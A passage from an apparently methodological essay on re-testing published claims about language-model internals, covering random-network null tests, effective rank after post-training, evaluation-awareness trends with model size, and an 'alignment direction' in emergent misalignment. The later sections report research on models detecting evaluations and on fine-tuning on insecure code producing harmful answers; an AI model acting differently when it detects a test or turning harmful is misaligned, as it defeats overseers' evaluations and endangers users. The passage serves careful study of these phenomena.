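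Using natural values does not remove the problem entirely, because values that are each normal in their own model can be abnormal when combined. In Gemma 3 1B, whose activations had moved far from the base model's, replacing the component along any of these baseline directions disrupted the model, and the effect on web text could not be separated from that disruption.

Zhou replies with three checks on the recombined halves. Putting a model's own activations back into it reproduced its output exactly, which rules out errors in the code. Rotating one model's activations to fit the other's barely changed the average C (1.609 before, 1.615 after), so a simple misalignment of coordinates does not explain the positive value. C also stayed positive in all five families at every cut Zhou tried, from 40% of the network's depth to the last layer.

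Even with these checks, a recombined network is still artificial. A positive C could mean that the tuned upper half relies on information that the tuned lower half prepares, or that the upper half works badly on any unfamiliar input. OpenMath2 is some evidence against the second explanation, because its upper half worked well on the base model's activations. The code-word experiment is better evidence, because the two fine-tunes differed in C although their updates were nearly equal in size. Zhou claims only a local difference in how a late change uses the activations below it, and does not claim that recombined networks predict how either model behaves in use.

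## Re-testing published claims

Researchers can also apply these controls to results that are already in print. An audit of a published claim takes four steps:

1. Write down what the researchers measured: the object (weights, updates or activations), the inputs, the formula, and how they combined layers and prompts. The description should avoid the words of the conclusion, such as "alignment" or "superficial".
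2. List what else could produce the same number. Candidates include a prompt format that only one model received, the wording of the prompts, a bias in the reading tool, noise, the choice of the best layer, and effects that any further training would have.
3. Look for a control that separates the claim from these alternatives, first in the appendices and released files, and run it if nobody has.
4. Restate the claim at the strength that remains. It may stand, stand in a narrower form, or stay undecided. A missing control doesn't make a claim false.

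The third step takes the most judgement, because the outcome depends on what the auditor chooses as the comparison.

### Methods that find structure in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time tested many small brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, and it found some that appeared to respond. At a significance threshold of 0.05, 10,000 independent tests on noise produce about 500 false positives.

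*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives examples of interpretability methods that return plausible explanations for neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Maps of the pixels that matter to an image classifier can still look sensible after its weights are randomised. Sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers, and methods that search for circuits or match a network to a hypothesised algorithm also succeed on random networks.

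In a small demonstration of their own, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised BERT, an older language model, and correlated its activations with whether each review was positive. Many correlations passed the 0.05 threshold, though a correction for the number of tests would remove them. A probe on the same activations also beat guessing, and that effect is real. Random layers scramble the word vectors but don't erase them, so a probe can still pick up which words a review contains.

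The proposed remedy is a hypothesis test. The researcher applies the same method to B copies of the network with freshly randomised weights and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. The researchers tried the test with 100 copies on three probing tasks:

- For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies.
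- For parts of speech, only the middle layers were.
- For the latitude and longitude of named places, a small Pythia model had much of the information in its word embeddings (R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect prediction). The researchers kept the embeddings and randomised only the layers above them, which lowered the figure to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained layers did better than that, by about 25 standard deviations at the end of the network.

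The sentiment test did not detect a difference, but this is not evidence that there is none, since the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

An explanation that beats a random network is not necessarily the only one that fits. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Keeping A and setting B to zero reproduces every output, and so does keeping B and setting A to zero. A researcher who stops after one of these experiments would report half of the mechanism. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 reveals the error, because the network outputs 1 while the account based on B alone predicts 0. Without that test, the first two experiments show only that either unit is enough to reproduce the outputs.

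A fair objection is that a random network is often the wrong comparison. The part-of-speech probes failed the test at many layers partly because the embeddings already carry the information. The researchers concede that the model can still use this information at those layers, so the test shows only that the layers added little to it. In studies of fine-tuning, a random network is also a weak baseline, just as a random matrix is for rank. The natural comparisons are the base model and a model fine-tuned on something else. The researchers accept that different null models suit different questions, and they ask authors to report their choice. An author can still choose a null that the claim is sure to beat, so an auditor has to check whether the null matches the claim. The researchers also exempt exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses without testing them.

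### An unchanged rank as evidence that post-training is superficial

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timber*, compared the weights of seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Qwen3 families. The entropy effective rank of each weight matrix, which averaged about 85% of the maximum, was nearly identical before and after post-training. For example, one matrix in Qwen3-14B had an effective rank of 935 in both versions. The researchers infer that post-training mostly preserves the directions along which the weights act, and therefore the knowledge from pretraining. They take this as new support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

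The effective rank of a matrix depends only on its singular values, which contain no information about directions. For example, a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1 has an effective rank of 1.89. Swapping its rows swaps the two output coordinates but leaves the singular values, and therefore the effective rank, unchanged. An unchanged effective rank therefore can't show that the directions stayed the same.

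Altaf reproduced the measurement on two of the seven pairs. Post-training changed the effective rank of the weights by 0.13% in Qwen3-0.6B and by 0.06% in Qwen3-8B. Altaf then replaced the real update with a random one of the same size, matrix by matrix, and tested the resulting models on the GSM8K math problems:

| Qwen3-0.6B | Change in effective rank | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 59.5% |
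| Base model plus random update (two draws) | 0.50% | 4.1%, 4.8% |
| Base model plus the real singular values in random directions | 0.48% | 5.8% |
| Instruct model (base model plus real update) | 0.13% | 64.5% |

A random update leaves the rank almost as stable as post-training does, but it severely damages the model. The rank's stability therefore doesn't distinguish a shallow change from a deep or destructive one. Many of the damaged models' answers hit the length limit, but that doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, because only 7% to 8% of their finished answers were correct, compared with 63% for the base model.

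Across seven pairs of base and instruct models, the real update moved the rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than the random one. Post-training therefore does have structure, but it is visible only in comparison with the random update. Altaf notes that none of this shows post-training is deep. The results don't affect the behavioural evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, and the accuracy test covers only one model and one task.

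#### The weight edit

Wu and colleagues also proposed a practical use for the effective rank. They argue that instruction tuning improves a model's single answers but makes its repeated answers less varied, and they try to recover some variety by moving the weights partway back to the base model. They take the singular value decomposition of the weight update, keep the k strongest directions, where k is the update's effective rank, and multiply the rest by a factor λ below 1.

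The edit raised the average over five benchmarks in all seven models, by 0.38 to 1.71 points. Wu and colleagues chose λ for each model from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 using a separate mathematics competition, AIME 2024. In every model, the chosen value was also best or tied for best on the reported benchmarks, so the gains may be partly due to selection. With λ fixed at the recommended 0.2, the gains range from 0.04 to 1.71 points, and their average falls from 0.88 to 0.64. Each of the two largest gains comes mostly from one benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 75.7% to 82.4% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense, and Qwen3-0.6B rose from 23.7% to 28.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions.

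Altaf tested the edit on Qwen3-0.6B. The cutoff keeps 98.9% of the update's energy at full strength, so the edit changes only the remaining 1.1%. The table shows changes from the unedited model in percentage points, with 95% intervals. Pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight sampled answers is right. The second row shows the effect of shrinking the whole update evenly, to about 75% of its size on GSM8K and roughly two thirds on GPQA-Diamond.

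| | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, pass@8 | GPQA-Diamond, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit with λ = 0.2 | 0.0 (−0.8 to +0.8) | +0.2 (−1.4 to +1.8) | +0.9 (−2.1 to +4.0) |
| Whole update shrunk evenly | +3.4 (+2.4 to +4.5) | +2.7 (+1.1 to +4.2) | −3.1 (−7.1 to +0.9) |

Shrinking the whole update uniformly did better than the edit on GSM8K, so the cutoff does not produce the gain there. But uniform shrinking does not reliably improve results. It seems to have hurt on GPQA-Diamond, where Altaf shrank the update more. Wu and colleagues found that on Llama-3.2-1B, shrinking the update to 95% of its size helped slightly, and shrinking it further did increasing damage.

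The re-test is strong evidence against the five-point gain on GPQA-Diamond, because its intervals there exclude five points under Altaf's settings. It is weak evidence against the smaller gains, because the intervals don't exclude one to three points and most of the gains Wu and colleagues report are below one point. The GSM8K test is more precise, but Wu and colleagues didn't use that benchmark. Altaf also used a different prompt and answer-extraction method and a shorter length limit, although doubling the limit made no difference. The re-test covers only one model and leaves out Qwen3's thinking mode, where Wu and colleagues also report gains.

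### Two claims about evaluation awareness and model size

Noël found both rising and falling trends with model size across 36 pairs of framings, and also re-analyzed two published studies of evaluation awareness. The re-analysis was possible only because both groups had released their score files and directions. One claim held up under the check Noël could run, and the other did not.

#### The score that rises with size

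Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported that the score rises with the number of parameters across 15 models, with a correlation of +0.600. The score comes from the layer whose AUC is furthest from 0.5, so a model with more layers has more chances of a high score. Depending on the model, the layers in this study were equivalent to between 4 and 44 independent ones. If noise moves each layer's AUC by about 0.03, the largest of 4 independent deviations is typically about 0.04 and the largest of 44 about 0.07, so choosing the best layer could in principle have created the whole trend.

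Noël estimated how much of each score this choice alone would produce and subtracted it. This removed 30% of the reported score for the median model, but the amount hardly grew with model size. The correlation fell only from +0.600 to +0.561, so this objection does not overturn the claim.

The published trend has not been put through the harder tests. Testing it against a content-free direction would require running all 15 models, some with 70 billion parameters. The study also used only one way of announcing a test, so the trend might not hold with another wording. In addition, two of the released score files appear to have their layers and test items swapped. The published figure can be reproduced only by reading the files as stored, and the sign of the trend depends on which reading is correct. Noël has asked the authors and takes no position on which it is.

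Chaudhary and colleagues also left the Qwen family out of their main analysis because its small models scored unusually high. They suspected that these models had seen the benchmark in training. Such contamination should raise a model's score under any wording, but Noël found that the small Qwen2.5 models outscored the large ones under only 18 of the 36 pairs of framings. That doesn't rule out contamination, but the wording could also have produced the pattern that led to the exclusion.

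#### The layer where the score peaks

Manek (2026) reported that the depth of the best layer shifts with model size across 11 models. The best layer is hard to locate when the AUC is nearly flat across layers. If the AUC is between 0.79 and 0.81 at every layer from 10 to 20 of a 32-layer model, changing a few test items can move the peak by a third of the network's depth while the score barely changes.

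Noël resampled the test items and recorded the peak layer each time. The peak ranged across 26% of the layers for the median model and 83% for one model. Noël calls the depth "not identified". The peak depth may well shift with model size, but a single peak layer per model isn't enough to establish that. A trend can sometimes be detected despite random errors in the 11 depths, so the direct test would be to recompute the trend on every resampled set of items. Publishing the spread of peak layers for each model would let others run this test.

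The highest score in Manek's Qwen2.5 range, 0.190 for the 7B model, has a separate problem. It is lower than the average score for a direction with randomly flipped labels, which is 0.220 or 0.203 depending on which of the two prompt layouts in the released notebook was used.

### A direction named "alignment"

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a chat model on code with security flaws can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that this training erodes the alignment added by instruction tuning, so the base model's behaviour returns, rather than teaching the model new misbehaviour.

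Giordani compared three 32-billion-parameter models: the base model Qwen2.5-Coder, its Instruct version, and a copy of the Instruct version fine-tuned on insecure code. Giordani ran all three on examples of insecure code, joined the activations at the first 64 response tokens of each example into one vector, and averaged these vectors over examples. At each layer, the "alignment direction" is the Instruct average minus the base average. Along this direction, the insecure model stayed close to the Instruct model in the early layers and moved towards the base model from about layer 30 on.

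#### The prompt format

Giordani doesn't state whether any of the three models were given the examples in a chat template, and the paper omits the link to its code for anonymous review. If only the two tuned models had the template, the direction would include the template's effect. But both tuned models would share that effect, which should pull the insecure model towards the Instruct model. The reported drift is away from the Instruct model, so this mismatch probably didn't cause it. Running the insecure model without the template and the Instruct model with it could have caused the drift.

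#### What the direction contains

The direction includes everything that instruction tuning changed, such as answering style and confidence, and alignment is only one part of that. Suppose an activation has two entries, one for chat style and one for safety. The base model is at (0, 0) and the Instruct model at (10, 1), so the direction is v = (10, 1). The position of a third model M along it is

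t = (M · v) / (v · v)

which is 0 for the base model and 1 for the Instruct model. A model at (6, 1), which has lost some chat style and kept all of its safety, has t = 61/101 = 0.60 and looks 40% reverted. A model at (10, 0), which has lost all of its safety and kept its style, has t = 100/101 = 0.99 and looks intact.

Giordani's appendices contain some of the controls that bear on this. Directions computed from harmless code, from true answers to trivia questions and from two sets of harmful answers all show the same drift. Giordani takes this as a sign that the erosion is general. A general loss of chat style would look the same. The average log probability that each model gives to a fixed set of answers (closer to zero means more likely) points to a broad change too:

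| Answers | Base | Instruct | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless code | −57.8 | −91.1 | −39.3 |
| True answers to trivia questions | −43.1 | −77.5 | −33.9 |
| Insecure code | −49.7 | −105.4 | −18.3 |
| Harmful answers | −171.2 | −235.3 | −164.7 |

The Instruct model gives every kind of text, including harmless text, a lower probability than the base model does, and this holds across all nine datasets in the paper. The low probability it gives harmful answers is therefore weak evidence that it suppresses harm specifically. Tuned models tend to concentrate probability on their own phrasing, which makes text written by anyone else less likely.

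Another control compares the strongest directions of the Instruct-minus-base difference on insecure code, harmful answers, and refusals of the same harmful requests. One direction for insecure code closely matches one for harmful answers and points opposite to one for refusals. Giordani treats this reversal as further evidence of an alignment axis. But these directions are singular vectors, whose signs are arbitrary, so unless something fixes the signs, the result shows only that the directions are related.

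#### The missing control

The most informative control would be a harmless fine-tune. Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code with a user who asks for it for teaching purposes. Neither kind became broadly misaligned. If these models drift towards the base model as far as the insecure model does, the drift doesn't track misalignment. If they stay near the Instruct model, Giordani's explanation becomes much more convincing. To test whether the drift affects behaviour, one could move the insecure model's activations back along the direction and check whether its answers become safe again.

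The projection supports the claim that fine-tuning on insecure code moved the model's later layers part of the way back along the difference between the Instruct and base models. None of this shows that the erosion account is wrong.

| Claim | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training is superficial, because the effective rank of the weights barely changes | Random update of the same size | The measurement holds but doesn't support the conclusion: the random update moves the rank by 0.5% and cuts GSM8K accuracy from 59.5% to 4–6% |
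| Evaluation awareness rises with model size | Subtracting what the choice of the best layer adds | Stands against this control (correlation +0.561, from +0.600); untested with other wordings |
| The layer where evaluation awareness peaks shifts with model size | Resampling the test items | Undecided: the peak moves over 26% of the layers in the median model |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code erodes alignment | Other datasets (run); harmless fine-tune and stated prompt format (missing) | Undecided: the drift towards the base model may reflect a general loss of chat tuning |
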